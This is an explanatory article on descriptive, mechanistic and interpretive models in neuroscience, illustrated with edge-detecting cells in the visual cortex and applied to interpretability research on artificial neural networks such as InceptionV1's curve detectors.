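# Descriptive, mechanistic and interpretive explanation of artificial neural networks

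## Three kinds of model for three questions about a nervous system

Descriptive, mechanistic and interpretive explanation are three ways to explain a system that processes information, such as a brain or an artificial neural network. A descriptive explanation sets out what the system does. A mechanistic explanation shows how the system's parts produce that behaviour. An interpretive explanation gives a reason for the system's form, usually a goal that the form serves. The scheme comes from computational neuroscience, which studies the brain with mathematical models and simulations. It does not require the system to be alive, so it extends readily to artificial neural networks, the programs behind current image recognisers and chatbots. However, AI researchers do not usually classify their work this way.

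The usual source for the scheme is the opening of Dayan and Abbott's textbook *Theoretical Neuroscience* (2001). It defines descriptive models as compact, accurate summaries of large amounts of experimental data. These models may borrow loosely from anatomy or biophysics, but their main purpose is to describe phenomena, not to explain them. Researchers build mechanistic models from known anatomy, physiology and circuitry to show how a nervous system operates. They build interpretive models from principles of computation and information theory to explore what some aspect of the system contributes to behaviour and thought, and so why it operates as it does. In *Welcome to CSE/NEUBEH 528*, the first lecture of a University of Washington course that uses the textbook, Rao (2017) recast the definitions as three skills students should have: describing quantitatively what a component is doing, simulating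 neurons and networks on a computer, and formulating the principles behind their operation.

Two decades after the textbook, Levenstein, Alvarez and colleagues (2023) restated the scheme with two changes in *On the Role of Theory and Modeling in Neuroscience*. They call the third kind "normative", which other neuroscientists use interchangeably with "interpretive". They also count a good description as an explanation, because they define an explanation as a proposed solution to an empirical problem, and "what is the phenomenon?" is often a scientist's first problem.

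Their running example is the place cell, a neuron in the hippocampus (a brain region important for memory and navigation) that fires when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. A descriptive model of the cell is an equation that relates firing to position. One common choice is a bell-shaped bump,

r(x) = r_max · exp(−|x − c|² / 2σ²)

where r is the firing rate at position x, r_max the highest rate, c the centre of the cell's preferred spot and σ its width. Three fitted numbers then stand in for thousands of recorded spikes, and they leave open where the bump comes from. For that, a modeller needs a mechanism: signals arriving from other brain structures, connections within the hippocampus and processes inside each neuron, put together so that their interaction yields the firing. Someone could have all of this and still wonder why an animal should have such cells. The interpretive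 answer appeals to its need to encode its location accurately, and a researcher can make that need precise by modelling a navigation task.

After giving their definitions, Dayan and Abbott warn that modellers often mistakenly assume a more detailed model must be better. A model connects two levels of description, so it needs enough detail to relate to the lower level and enough simplicity to give clear results at the higher one. Levenstein and colleagues illustrate the choice with associative memory, the recall of a whole pattern from a fragment. A detailed model simulates networks of cortical cells branch by branch, with specific ion currents in each. Its results can be compared with experiments in many ways, but it needs extensive calibration, and one missing or badly tuned parameter can spoil it. At the other extreme, the Hopfield network has units that take only the values +1 and −1,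 symmetrical connections and a very simple update rule. It yields no predictions about ion currents, but its lessons depend less on facts that nobody has measured.

A model can also be too simple. In *Theoretical Neuroscience Rising*, Abbott (2008) dismissed the truly realistic model as no more useful than the map in Borges's story that was as large as the empire it depicted, but also described a simplification that went badly wrong. In early models of memory, connection strengths could grow without limit. In 1994, Daniel Amit and Stefano Fusi showed that the storage capacity of these models collapses when the strengths are bounded and new memories keep arriving, so the convenient assumption had changed how the network worked.

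### One set of equations, two labels

Whether a model is descriptive or mechanistic depends on the problem a researcher uses it to solve. Levenstein and colleagues make the point with the most famous equations in neuroscience, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 to account for the action potential, or spike, the brief electrical pulse that travels along a nerve fibre. The main equation adds up the currents across the fibre's membrane:

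C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

Here V is the voltage across the membrane, C its capacitance and I the current that an experimenter injects. The last three terms are a sodium current, a potassium current and a small leak. Each is a conductance (how easily the ions pass) multiplied by the difference between V and the voltage E at which that current would stop. The quantities m, h and n lie between 0 and 1, and each changes with voltage and time according to its own equation, which makes four coupled equations in all. Hodgkin and Huxley fitted the conductances to measurements they made on the squid giant axon while holding its voltage at set values. They then calculated the shape, threshold and speed of the spike without further adjustment, and the results agreed well with experiment.

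Hodgkin and Huxley (1952) cautioned readers against concluding that they had found the mechanism. They regarded the equations as only "an empirical description" of how the membrane's permeability to sodium and potassium changes over time, and thought that equations of a very different form would probably have worked as well. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist*, a history of the work that followed, notes that none of their papers mentions ion channels, the pores through which the ions pass. Later researchers, working with the equations, discovered the gates that open and close these pores. Neuroscientists now interpret the variables m, h and n as the probabilities that these gates are open, a change described in the Marine Biological Laboratory's historical archive.

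But already in 1952, Hodgkin and Huxley considered it established that permeability changes of this kind were enough to explain the spike, which is a claim about how the spike arises. Their equations only described how permeability changes, but they already gave a mechanism for the spike, with the permeability changes as its parts.

The integrate-and-fire neuron, a cruder model, also shows that whether a model is mechanistic depends on the phenomenon being explained. In this model, which Abbott traces back to Lapicque in 1907, incoming current charges the membrane and some of the charge leaks away. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the modeller records a spike and resets the voltage. The model is only a description of the voltage itself, since it contains none of the channels that produce it. But it is a mechanistic model of how a neuron turns inputs into output spikes, because the charging,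 the leak and the threshold are the working parts of that process.

In a 2020 preprint, Levenstein and colleagues noted wide disagreement over what the three terms refer to. Montague (2002), reviewing Dayan and Abbott's textbook in *Uniting the confederation*, used "mechanism" to mean a mathematical description of neural phenomena, which is almost the opposite of their sense. He also wrote that, as he read, he kept asking whether a set of equations simply described a neural response or contained something more fundamental.

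### What an interpretive model must specify

Nobody could test the statement "the visual system is for seeing", though it is loosely an interpretive explanation. For a quantitative version, according to Levenstein and colleagues, the modeller must state an objective, which is a quantity that defines how well the system performs, and the constraints under which the system pursues it. The modeller must also assume a process that pushes the system towards the objective. In models of the retina, for instance, the objective is to allow the best possible reconstruction of the incoming image from the neurons' responses. The constraints are signal degradation and a limited number of noisy neurons, and the process is evolution.

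Laporte, Galbraith and Kording, in *Week 1, Day 1*, a tutorial for the online school Neuromatch Academy, work through an example small enough to compute. Spikes cost energy, so suppose that a neuron's energy budget fixes its average firing rate. What pattern of gaps between spikes would then convey the most information? The objective is Shannon's entropy,

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of a gap of length x. Entropy measures, in bits, how unpredictable the gaps are. The constraint is a mean gap of 25 milliseconds, and the tutorial sorts the gaps into bins 5 milliseconds wide. A neuron that fires like a metronome has an entropy of 0, because a listener who knows the next gap in advance learns nothing from it. If the gaps spread evenly between 0 and 50 milliseconds, the entropy is 3.32 bits. With an exponential distribution, in which short gaps are common and long ones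 rare, it rises to 3.77 bits, and mathematicians can prove that for a fixed mean no other distribution does better.

An experimenter who finds exponential gaps between a real neuron's spikes thus has a possible reason for them. But the calculation includes no process that would bring a neuron to this optimum, and exponential gaps also appear whenever spikes occur at random at a constant rate, even if they provide no benefit.

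Biologists most often invoke evolution as the optimising process, but Levenstein and colleagues caution that it does not guarantee an optimum, because genetic search has limits. A mismatch between model and animal can still be informative. Subjects in foraging experiments tend to stay at a reward site longer than would maximise their total reward, and modellers have made this behaviour optimal by adding a penalty for regret to the objective. Levenstein and colleagues treat such revisions as a way to discover hidden goals and constraints. This can work, but a modeller who is free to add penalties can make almost any behaviour optimal, so each added penalty needs independent evidence.

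Interpretive explanation is also possible where nobody can assign a clear function to each part. Cao and Yamins's *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021) proposes that we can then ask what selection or optimisation favoured in the system as a whole, and how constraints shaped the solution. Yamins applies this idea to the artificial networks that neuroscientists use as models of the visual system, which he thinks are best understood as products of optimisation for a task. Interpretive explanation has an advantage here that it lacks in biology, because engineers choose the training objective and run the optimisation themselves rather than having to conjecture about the distant past.

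### Artificial networks in brief

An artificial network consists of units, also known as artificial neurons. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is a constant offset, and the output a is the unit's activation. A common choice for f keeps positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. With weights 2 and −1, inputs 0.8 and 0.5, and no offset, the activation is 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1. Swapping the two inputs lowers it to 0.2, so the unit responds mainly to the first input, while the second reduces its activation.

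Real neurons are far more complicated than binary artificial neurons, but Lynn (2025) found that models equivalent to the artificial ones account for most of the variability in neuronal activity in recordings from several brain regions and species. In these models, each input has its own effect and combinations of inputs add nothing further. This is a descriptive success in the sense above, but it doesn't explain how a living cell, with its branching inputs, comes to behave so simply.

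Designers arrange units in layers. The first layer receives the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Its activations are the inputs to the second layer, and so on up to the last layer, whose activations are the network's output, perhaps one score for "cat" and another for "dog". Before training, the designers fix the architecture, which consists of the number of layers, the number of units in each, the pattern of connections and the function f. The weights usually start as random numbers, and training adjusts them.

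Training needs an objective, normally in the form of a loss, a number that is large when the network's answers are bad. The standard method for lowering it is gradient descent. For every weight, the computer works out how much the loss L would change if that weight changed slightly (the gradient, ∂L/∂w), then moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

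where η sets the size of the step. Take a network with a single weight of 0.5, an input of 1 and a desired output of 1. Its output is 0.5. If the loss is the squared error, it stands at 0.25 and the gradient is −1. A step with η = 0.1 raises the weight to 0.6 and cuts the loss to 0.16. Large networks repeat this for billions of weights over enormous numbers of examples. Backpropagation, an efficient way to compute all the gradients at once, made it practical to train networks with several layers, and Abbott credits its spread in the mid-1980s with drawing many researchers into the field.

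Researchers can inspect every weight in a trained network, which neuroscientists cannot do with the connections in a brain. Abbott argued in 2008 that this complete wiring diagram would explain little. He thought a researcher given all the equations and connections probably could not deduce the network's task or, if told the task, how the network performs it. The builders could also supply a differently wired network that did the same task. Abbott concluded that what matters about an artificial network is how people constructed and trained it, which in effect ranks the interpretive mode above the mechanistic one. His pessimism about mechanism was too sweeping, since researchers have now worked out in detail how some networks carry out particular computations. But his point about differently wired networks still holds, so a mechanism found in one trained network need not be present in another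 that does the same task.

The terms "interpretability" and "mechanistic interpretability" in AI research are easy to confuse with Dayan and Abbott's categories. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Most of its findings are descriptive, such as which images activate a unit, or mechanistic, such as how units in one layer feed a detector in the next. An interpretive explanation, by contrast, accounts for a detector by the objective and constraints that favoured it. In mechanistic interpretability, a branch of the field, researchers try to reverse-engineer trained networks by tracing computations through the weights. They spend much of their time on description, because they have to know what a unit responds to before they can ask how its inputs produce that response. Mechanistic explanations also come from outside this branch. For example, a mathematician can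 show how gradients shrink on their way back through many layers, and so why the early layers of a deep network may hardly learn. This explains a behaviour by the network's parts and their interactions, without inspecting any trained units.

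## The three modes applied to edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex

Rao's lecture introduces the three kinds of model with one example, the cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges and bars at particular angles. Signals reach these cells in stages. The retina, at the back of the eye, turns light into electrical signals. Its output neurons, the ganglion cells, send these along the optic nerve to the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay station deep in the brain. LGN cells send fibres to the primary visual cortex, or V1.

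In 1953 Stephen Kuffler showed that a ganglion cell in a cat responds in opposite ways to light in a small round area and light in the ring around it. In an "on-centre" cell, light in the centre raises the firing rate and light in the ring lowers it. In an "off-centre" cell, the effects are reversed. LGN cells have the same two layouts. The patch of the visual field that influences a cell, together with its internal layout, is the cell's receptive field.

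### What the cells respond to

When David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel tried Kuffler's spots on cells in the cat's visual cortex, the cells did not fire. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, the breakthrough came in 1958, when they inserted a slide with a black dot into the instrument that projected the spots and a cell suddenly fired "like a machine gun". Ringach (2004) recounts in *Mapping receptive fields in primary visual cortex* that the cell was responding to the moving shadow of the slide's edge, not to the dot, and only when the shadow lay within a narrow range of angles.

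Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*, recorded from several hundred cells in lightly anaesthetised cats. They studied 45 closely, for two to nine hours each, mapping where a small spot of light raised or lowered the firing rate. One cell responded weakly to a spot 1 degree across in the middle of its receptive field, and not at all to an 8-degree spot that covered the whole field. A vertical slit of light, 1 degree by 8, drove it strongly, while a horizontal slit of the same size had no effect. The layout of the field explains these responses, because light excited the cell in a narrow vertical strip and inhibited it on either side. The vertical slit filled the strip and missed the flanks, while the horizontal slit covered only a little of the strip and more of the flanks.

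Three years later, Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*, classified 233 of 303 cells as "simple". A simple cell has separate excitatory and inhibitory regions. The effects of light add up within a region and cancel between opposing regions, so a map made with small spots of light roughly predicts the response to other shapes. Turning a slit of light more than 5 or 10 degrees from the preferred angle usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. The other 70 cells, which they called "complex", also preferred a particular angle but responded to a suitable bar or edge at many positions within their fields.

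Mapping by hand is slow, and it yields outlines where a modeller would like numbers. Reverse correlation supplies the numbers. The experimenter shows the animal random noise, in which the brightness of every pixel varies independently, and records the spikes. For each spike, the experimenter then looks up the image that was on the screen a fixed time earlier, and averages all these images:

C(x, y, τ) = (1/n) Σᵢ s(x, y, tᵢ − τ)

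Here s is the brightness at position (x, y) relative to the average brightness, tᵢ is the time of the i-th of n spikes, and τ is the delay. A pixel with no influence on the cell is bright before some spikes and dark before others, so its relative brightness averages to zero. The average is positive where light promotes firing and negative where light suppresses it.

Suppose the screen has two pixels, each randomly +1 (bright) or −1 (dark), and the cell fires only when the left one is bright. Averaged over the moments when the cell fires, the left pixel is +1 and the right one is 0. If the screen showed photographs instead of noise, this simple average would be misleading, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar. The right pixel would also have a positive average, even though it has no effect on the cell.

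Ringach traces the first such measurement of a simple cell in both space and time to Erich Sutter in 1975. Sutter did the averaging with two tape recorders, an oscilloscope and a camera. The distance between the recorders set the delay, and the images added up on film because the camera's shutter was left open.

Suitably scaled, the averages become the weights of a model that calculates a firing rate from the pixels just as an artificial unit calculates its activation. *Neural Encoding II* (2000), a draft chapter of Dayan and Abbott's textbook, describes a 1996 test in which Dan and colleagues derived the weights for an LGN cell from its responses to noise, then used them to predict its response to a film. The correlation between predicted and measured firing was 0.5, and two sets of recordings of the cell's responses to the same film agreed hardly any better.

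In a simple cell, the weights form parallel stripes that fade out with distance from the centre. The Gabor function, a wave under a bell-shaped envelope, summarises them:

D(x, y) = 1/(2πσₓσᵧ) · exp(−x²/2σₓ² − y²/2σᵧ²) · cos(kx − φ)

D is the weight at a point x degrees across the stripes and y degrees along them, measured from the centre of the field. The exponential is the envelope, with σₓ setting its width and σᵧ its length. The cosine produces the stripes. One full wave spans 2π/k degrees, so a larger k packs the stripes more closely, and φ shifts them within the envelope. The fraction at the front only sets the overall scale.

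With φ = 0, a positive stripe runs down the middle between two negative ones, which matches a bright bar. With φ = π/2, one side is positive and the other negative, which matches an edge. Rotating the coordinates gives any other preferred angle. Dayan and Abbott match one cell in a cat by setting σₓ to 1 degree, σᵧ to 2 degrees and 1/k to 0.56 degrees, which gives a wavelength of about 3.5 degrees.

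Jones and Palmer showed in 1987 that Gabor functions closely approximate the receptive fields of simple cells in cats, and Ringach found similar shapes in macaques. But the Gabor function is only a convenient summary, and other functions, such as derivatives of the bell curve, also fit. Gabor functions can also take many shapes that do not seem to occur in the cortex. When Ringach plotted the width and length of each field, measured in wavelengths of its stripes, the cells lay roughly along a single curve.

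The weights alone don't explain some of the cells' behaviour. A striped pattern at right angles to a cell's preferred pattern may not make the cell fire, yet it can suppress the response to the preferred pattern when the two are shown together. In a weighted sum, a pattern that contributes nothing alone should also change nothing when added to another. Modellers have accounted for this suppression by dividing each cell's output by the activity of a pool of other cells.

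### How wiring could produce a preferred angle

None of this shows how round fields in the LGN give rise to long, narrow ones in the cortex. In 1962 Hubel and Wiesel proposed that several on-centre LGN cells, whose field centres lie along a straight line, all excite the same cortical cell.

Small numbers are enough to show how this works. Give each LGN cell a field of 3 by 3 pixels, with a weight of +8 in the centre and −1 in the other eight places. A bar of light one pixel wide, running through the centre, covers the +8 and two of the −1s. The response is 8 − 1 − 1 = 6 for a vertical bar and also for a horizontal one, so the cell has no preferred angle. Now stack three such cells, with their centres one pixel apart vertically, and let a cortical cell add up their outputs. Its field is the sum of the three overlapping grids:

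| | Left | Middle | Right | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Row 2 | −2 | +7 | −2 | +3 |
| Row 3 | −3 | +6 | −3 | 0 |
| Row 4 | −2 | +7 | −2 | +3 |
| Row 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Column total | −9 | +18 | −9 | 0 |

The column totals are the responses to vertical bars, and the row totals are the responses to horizontal ones. A vertical bar through the three centres yields 18, because it contributes 6 through each LGN cell. A horizontal bar through the middle yields 0, because it contributes 6 through the middle cell but crosses only the surrounds of the other two, which contribute −3 each. No horizontal bar yields more than 3. Light over the whole field also yields 0, which is consistent with cortical cells' lack of response to large spots. The cortical cell thus has a preferred angle, although none of its inputs has one, and this preference comes only from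 how the inputs are arranged.

A firing rate cannot be negative, so the −3s represent decreases from a resting rate. Hubel and Wiesel assumed that the LGN cells fire steadily even without a stimulus, so light on their surrounds can reduce this firing and the excitation that reaches the cortical cell. If the LGN cells were silent at rest, the upper and lower cells would contribute 0 and the horizontal bar would yield 6. The cortical cell would still favour the vertical bar, by 18 to 6, and if it needed an input of 10 to fire, for example, it would not respond to the horizontal bar.

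The example also simplifies the LGN cells by making their centres and surrounds balance exactly. Most real LGN cells respond clearly to a spot that covers the whole receptive field. Hubel and Wiesel therefore suggested that off-centre cells might strengthen the inhibitory flanks. The version in *Neural Encoding II* has three on-centre cells in a line with three off-centre cells on either side.

For complex cells, the best-known description and the proposed mechanism differ. The description uses two Gabor-weighted sums, L₁ and L₂, whose stripes are offset by a quarter of a wave. As a grating (a pattern of regular stripes) shifts across the field, L₁ varies as a cosine and L₂ as a sine. Since cos² + sin² = 1, the sum L₁² + L₂² stays the same wherever the stripes fall, as a complex cell's response roughly does. Dayan and Abbott see little indication that complex cells actually square their inputs,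 and they treat this model as purely descriptive. In Hubel and Wiesel's mechanism, which involves no squaring, several simple cells with the same preferred angle but slightly different positions excite one complex cell, so a bar almost anywhere in the complex cell's field drives at least one of them. This mechanism is probably incomplete, since complex cells also receive signals from the LGN and from one another.

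### Evidence for and against the wiring

Hubel and Wiesel called their schemes "obviously tentative" and thought the techniques of the time were hopelessly inadequate for examining all the inputs to a cortical cell one by one. Later experimenters recorded from cortical cells and their LGN inputs at the same time. *A model for the origin and development of visual orientation selectivity* reports that these recordings showed on-centre and off-centre inputs converging on cortical cells in a pattern that fitted each cell's preferred angle. *Statistics and geometry of orientation selectivity in primary visual cortex* cites studies by Tanaka and by Reid and Alonso, who used reverse correlation and found that the inputs' receptive fields lined up with those of the cortical cells. In mice, the model in *ON/OFF domains shape receptive field structure in mouse visual cortex* reproduces the local variety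 of simple-cell fields by adding up a few nearby on and off signals.

The original scheme also assumed that the inputs have no preferred angle. *Subcortical orientation biases explain orientation selectivity of visual cortical cells* disputes this, citing 30 years of evidence for mild preferences in the retina and in the LGN of every species studied. Yet *Cortical layer-specific differences in stimulus selectivity revealed with high-field fMRI* describes the LGN inputs to the cat's cortex as completely untuned. The disagreement may partly reflect different stimuli, because the preferences in the cat's retina and LGN are considerably stronger for finer stripes. If the preferences are real, the lined-up inputs would strengthen an existing bias, and the wiring would account for less of the cortical cells' selectivity.

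The cortex also sharpens the preference after the inputs arrive. The firing threshold alone makes a cell 50 to 100 per cent more selective than the input it receives. Ringach and Shapley (2004), reviewing reverse-correlation studies, concluded that inhibition within the cortex matters for sharp tuning. According to *The Role of Thalamic Population Synchrony*, there is little dispute that LGN input establishes the basic preferred angle in the cortical layer where it arrives. Most competing models differ in how much inhibition they add and where. Hubel and Wiesel's wiring therefore still explains which angle a cell prefers, but it does not fully explain how narrowly the cell is tuned.

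### Why the fields might have this shape

Even a complete wiring diagram would not explain why a visual system has cells like these. In a lecture, Rao answers this question with the efficient coding hypothesis, which holds that the goal is to represent images as faithfully and economically as possible. A researcher can test such an idea by stating the goal as an equation, starting with random receptive fields, and letting a computer adjust them to suit natural images to see what they become.

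Bruno Olshausen and David Field did this in 1996 with sparse coding, in which only a few units are active for any one image. Their model rebuilds a small patch of an image, I, by adding up patterns Bᵢ, each multiplied by the activity aᵢ of one unit. Training minimises

E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢBᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over all the pixels. The second is a penalty on activity, where S might be the absolute value of aᵢ and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

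For example, an image might have two pixels, both with brightness 1. A model could rebuild it from two patterns that cover one pixel each, with an activity of 1 for both, and the absolute values would add up to 2. It could rebuild the image equally well from one pattern that covers both pixels with weights of 0.71, at an activity of about 1.41, and the penalty would be smaller. The patterns must have a fixed overall size, or the model could shrink its activities by enlarging its patterns. The penalty therefore favours patterns that match structures that often occur in the images.

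Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from photographs of natural scenes. For each patch, the computer found the activities that made E smallest, then adjusted the patterns slightly by gradient descent to reduce E further. The patterns started out random and became small striped ones at many angles and scales. When Olshausen and Field mapped the units' receptive fields with single bright pixels, much as Hubel and Wiesel had used spots of light, the fields resembled those of simple cells. The photographs alone do not guarantee this result, because principal component analysis, an older method that rebuilds images from a few uncorrelated patterns, yields patterns that spread over the whole patch and mostly look nothing like cortical fields.

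Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski started from a different goal in 1997. Their method, independent component analysis, seeks weights that make the units' outputs u₁, …, uₙ statistically independent:

p(u₁, …, uₙ) = p(u₁) · … · p(uₙ)

In other words, knowing one output should give no information about the others. Raw pixels are far from independent, because a bright pixel usually has bright neighbours. The model has as many units as pixels, so it can recover the image exactly and needs no term for reconstruction error. When trained on natural scenes, it also produced small oriented edge filters (a filter is the grid of weights through which a unit responds to the image). The agreement with sparse coding is less striking than it looks, because sparse coding becomes mathematically equivalent to a form of independent component analysis if it has as many patterns as pixels and must reconstruct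 the image perfectly.

In predictive coding, which Rao and Dana Ballard applied to the visual cortex in 1999, each higher level of a network predicts the activity of the level below, and the lower level sends back only the errors. A simplified form of the objective is

E = α‖I − Ur‖² + β‖r − r̂‖² + penalties

where r holds the activities at the lower level, U the patterns with which they predict the image, and r̂ the activities that the higher level predicts. The constants α and β weight the two kinds of error. After training on natural images, the lower level of this network had oriented filters as well.

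All three objectives lead to filters that look like simple cells, so the resemblance cannot show which objective, if any, the brain serves. Artificial networks trained only to label photographs develop edge filters too. The three models share training on natural scenes, where edges are everywhere, and a goal that rewards a complete but efficient account of those scenes. The resemblance supports these shared features, which are close to Rao's guarded conclusion that the brain "may be trying to find faithful and efficient representations". It does not show how the brain acquires its filters. Gradient descent in these models could stand for evolution, development before birth or learning from visual experience, and the final filters do not distinguish between them.

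To choose between the objectives, researchers have to compare predictions on which they differ, such as the exact mix of field shapes. Ringach pointed out in 2004 that neither sparse coding nor independent component analysis, in the versions used at the time, reproduced the mix he had measured. Three years later Martin Rehn and Friedrich Sommer came much closer with a version of sparse coding that limits how many units are active rather than how strongly they respond. Their result favours a penalty on the number of active units over one on response strength. The presence of oriented filters alone could not distinguish between the two.

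Some cells in the visual cortex fire less when a bar extends past the ends of their receptive fields. Rao and Ballard's predictive coding network reproduces this effect. Short pieces of line in natural scenes usually belong to longer contours, so the network's higher level learns to predict long bars well, and they produce little error at the lower level. A short bar violates the prediction and produces a large error. When Rao and Ballard switched off the feedback from the higher level, the effect largely disappeared. This supports predictive coding, although ordinary inhibition from neighbouring cells could also weaken the response to a long bar.

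## Describing what the parts of an artificial network respond to

An edge filter in an artificial network might have nine weights, in three identical rows of (−1, 0, 1). The filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels in a 3 by 3 patch, where 0 is black and 1 is white. For a vertical edge with black on the left and white on the right, each row contributes 1, so the total is 3. At a horizontal edge, the left and right pixels in each row are equally bright, so they cancel and the total is 0. A uniform patch also gives 0, whatever its brightness. A vertical edge with white on the left gives −3, which becomes 0 in a unit that replaces negative sums with zero.

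A convolutional network applies each filter at every position in the image, so each filter produces a grid of activations, called a channel. The units in a channel all respond to the same pattern in different places, so researchers usually describe the channel as if it were a single unit.

AlexNet made such networks famous in 2012, when it won a photograph-labelling contest with an error rate of 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Its first layer has 96 filters, each 11 by 11 pixels in three colours. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* (Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair, 2018) likens many of them to receptive fields in V1, because they respond to stripes of a particular angle and spacing. Others are coloured blobs. AlexNet's designers had divided the layer between two graphics processors, and in every training run the filters on one processor mostly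 ignored colour while those on the other mostly depended on it. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, which covers a Google network from 2014, also lists units that resemble complex cells.

Researchers can display a first-layer filter as a picture because each weight applies to a pixel. Weights in later layers apply to the activations of other units, so they are much harder to interpret. Researchers therefore describe units in later layers the way Hubel and Wiesel described cells, by finding which inputs activate them.

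### Finding the inputs that drive a unit

The simplest method is to run many images through the network, record the unit's activation for each, and look at the few that produce the highest values. If they all contain dog heads, the unit may detect dog heads or something that usually appears with them, such as fur. Whole images can also be too coarse to show what a feature responds to. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) studied networks that cut an image into patches and found that early features often respond to only a few patches, sometimes just one. Displaying the patches with the highest activations worked better than displaying the whole image.

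Feature visualization makes an image instead of looking for one. The weights stay fixed, and the computer adjusts the pixels by gradient ascent, the reverse of the procedure that lowers the loss in training. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the rule as

x ← x + η · ∂f(x)/∂x

where x is the image, f(x) the unit's activation and η the size of the step. For the 3 by 3 filter, the gradient is simply the filter's own weights. Start with a grey patch, every pixel at 0.5, and let η be 0.1. Each step darkens the left column by 0.1 and lightens the right column by 0.1. After five steps the patch is black on the left and white on the right, and the activation has risen from 0 to 3. The middle column has no effect on the activation, so it stays grey. If the search had started from random noise, the middle column would still be noise, and a viewer might take it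 for part of what the unit detects.

In deep networks, an unconstrained search for images that excite a unit yields fine, meaningless patterns that excite it strongly but do not occur in real life (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, *Feature Visualization*, 2017). Researchers suppress these patterns by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, or by shifting, rotating and rescaling the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that still excite the unit after these changes are strengthened. They can also restrict the search to images that are realistic according to a second, generative network. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes recent methods of this kind based on diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. The resulting images look more natural, but it is harder to tell which parts come from the unit and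 which from the generator.

A single image can also show too little of what a unit responds to. One unit in InceptionV1 seemed to detect the tops of dog heads until Olah and colleagues generated several images for it at once, optimising them to differ from one another. Some of the new images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responds mainly to fur. Photographs from the dataset that activated the unit supported this, including one of a spoon similar to fur in colour and texture. For another unit, the varied images showed cats, foxes and cars.

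People can use such pictures to predict what a unit will respond to, but they predict better from ordinary photographs. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people images that strongly or weakly activate a channel of InceptionV1, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. People chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthetic images as the guide and 92 per cent with ordinary photographs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Experts did no better than novices.

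The absolute scores are probably inflated. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test on two other networks, but replaced the strongly activating examples with moderately activating ones that carried almost no information. People still scored 60 per cent on one network and 54 per cent on the other, apparently by ruling out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating examples. This shortcut cannot explain the advantage of photographs, which still led by 73 per cent to 65 when Borowski and colleagues showed only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones.

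Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, found a likely reason for the weakness of synthetic images. Each unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 stands for a known class, such as "crocodile". They compared the activations that real crocodile photographs and the synthetic crocodile image produce in earlier layers. Through the first two thirds of the network, the activations for the synthetic image were no more similar to those for real crocodiles than the activations for photographs of flowers or pizza were. Feature visualization shows an input that can activate a unit, but real images may activate it through different patterns of activity in earlier layers.

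Tuning curves, which come from neuroscience, describe weak responses as well as strong ones. The experimenter varies one property of the input, holds the others constant and plots the activation. The 3 by 3 filter gives 3 for a vertical edge, 2 for an edge at 45 degrees with white on the lower right, and 0 for a horizontal edge, so its curve peaks at the vertical and falls on either side.

### The curve detectors in InceptionV1

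*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest description of any small group of units in an image network. It covers ten units in one layer of InceptionV1. Researchers disagreed about whether single units have meanings, and curves were a good test case because they are only slightly more complex than edges and a computer can draw them in any variety. The paper claims that each unit responds to curves themselves and not to something that accompanies them, responds across many sizes, colours and textures, and has no important second function. It also claims that the ten units together cover all orientations.

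Feature visualization produced curves every time, even when the procedure rewarded variety. The team then studied one unit, 379, on ordinary photographs. It was active in only 11 per cent of cases, and strong activations were far rarer than weak ones. Images that activated it strongly contained curves at its preferred angle. Weaker activations came from curves that were too flat or slightly turned, and weighted sums near zero mostly came from straight lines. The most negative sums came from curves turned more than 45 degrees from the preferred angle.

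Many of the images that activated unit 379 most strongly were of clocks, so the unit might have been a clock detector. To check, the team multiplied each activation in the previous layer by the weight connecting it to unit 379. These products show which parts of the image raised or lowered the unit's activation. The clock images activated the unit strongly because of the clocks' curved rims.

Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing their activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way, and images with no curve. The groups separated well by activation, but strong activations are so rare that, across the whole dataset, most images he would class as curves would activate the unit weakly or not at all. The team therefore weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs, to estimate roughly how much it contributes to the unit's average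 output. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent.

The team attributes the other 45 per cent to noisy images and to faint curves that Cammarata missed, some of which became visible when they displayed the contributions from the previous layer. This is plausible, but one author did all the labelling, and looking for missed curves only in images that activated the unit is bound to favour the hypothesis.

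Drawn stimuli avoid the labelling problem. The team rendered curves of many radii and orientations and recorded the unit's activation for each. The most effective curves drove it up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. Rotating the curves produced a bell-shaped tuning curve for each of the ten units, and as one unit's activation fell, the next unit's rose. Units that respond to curves at two orientations partly fill some gaps between the ten.

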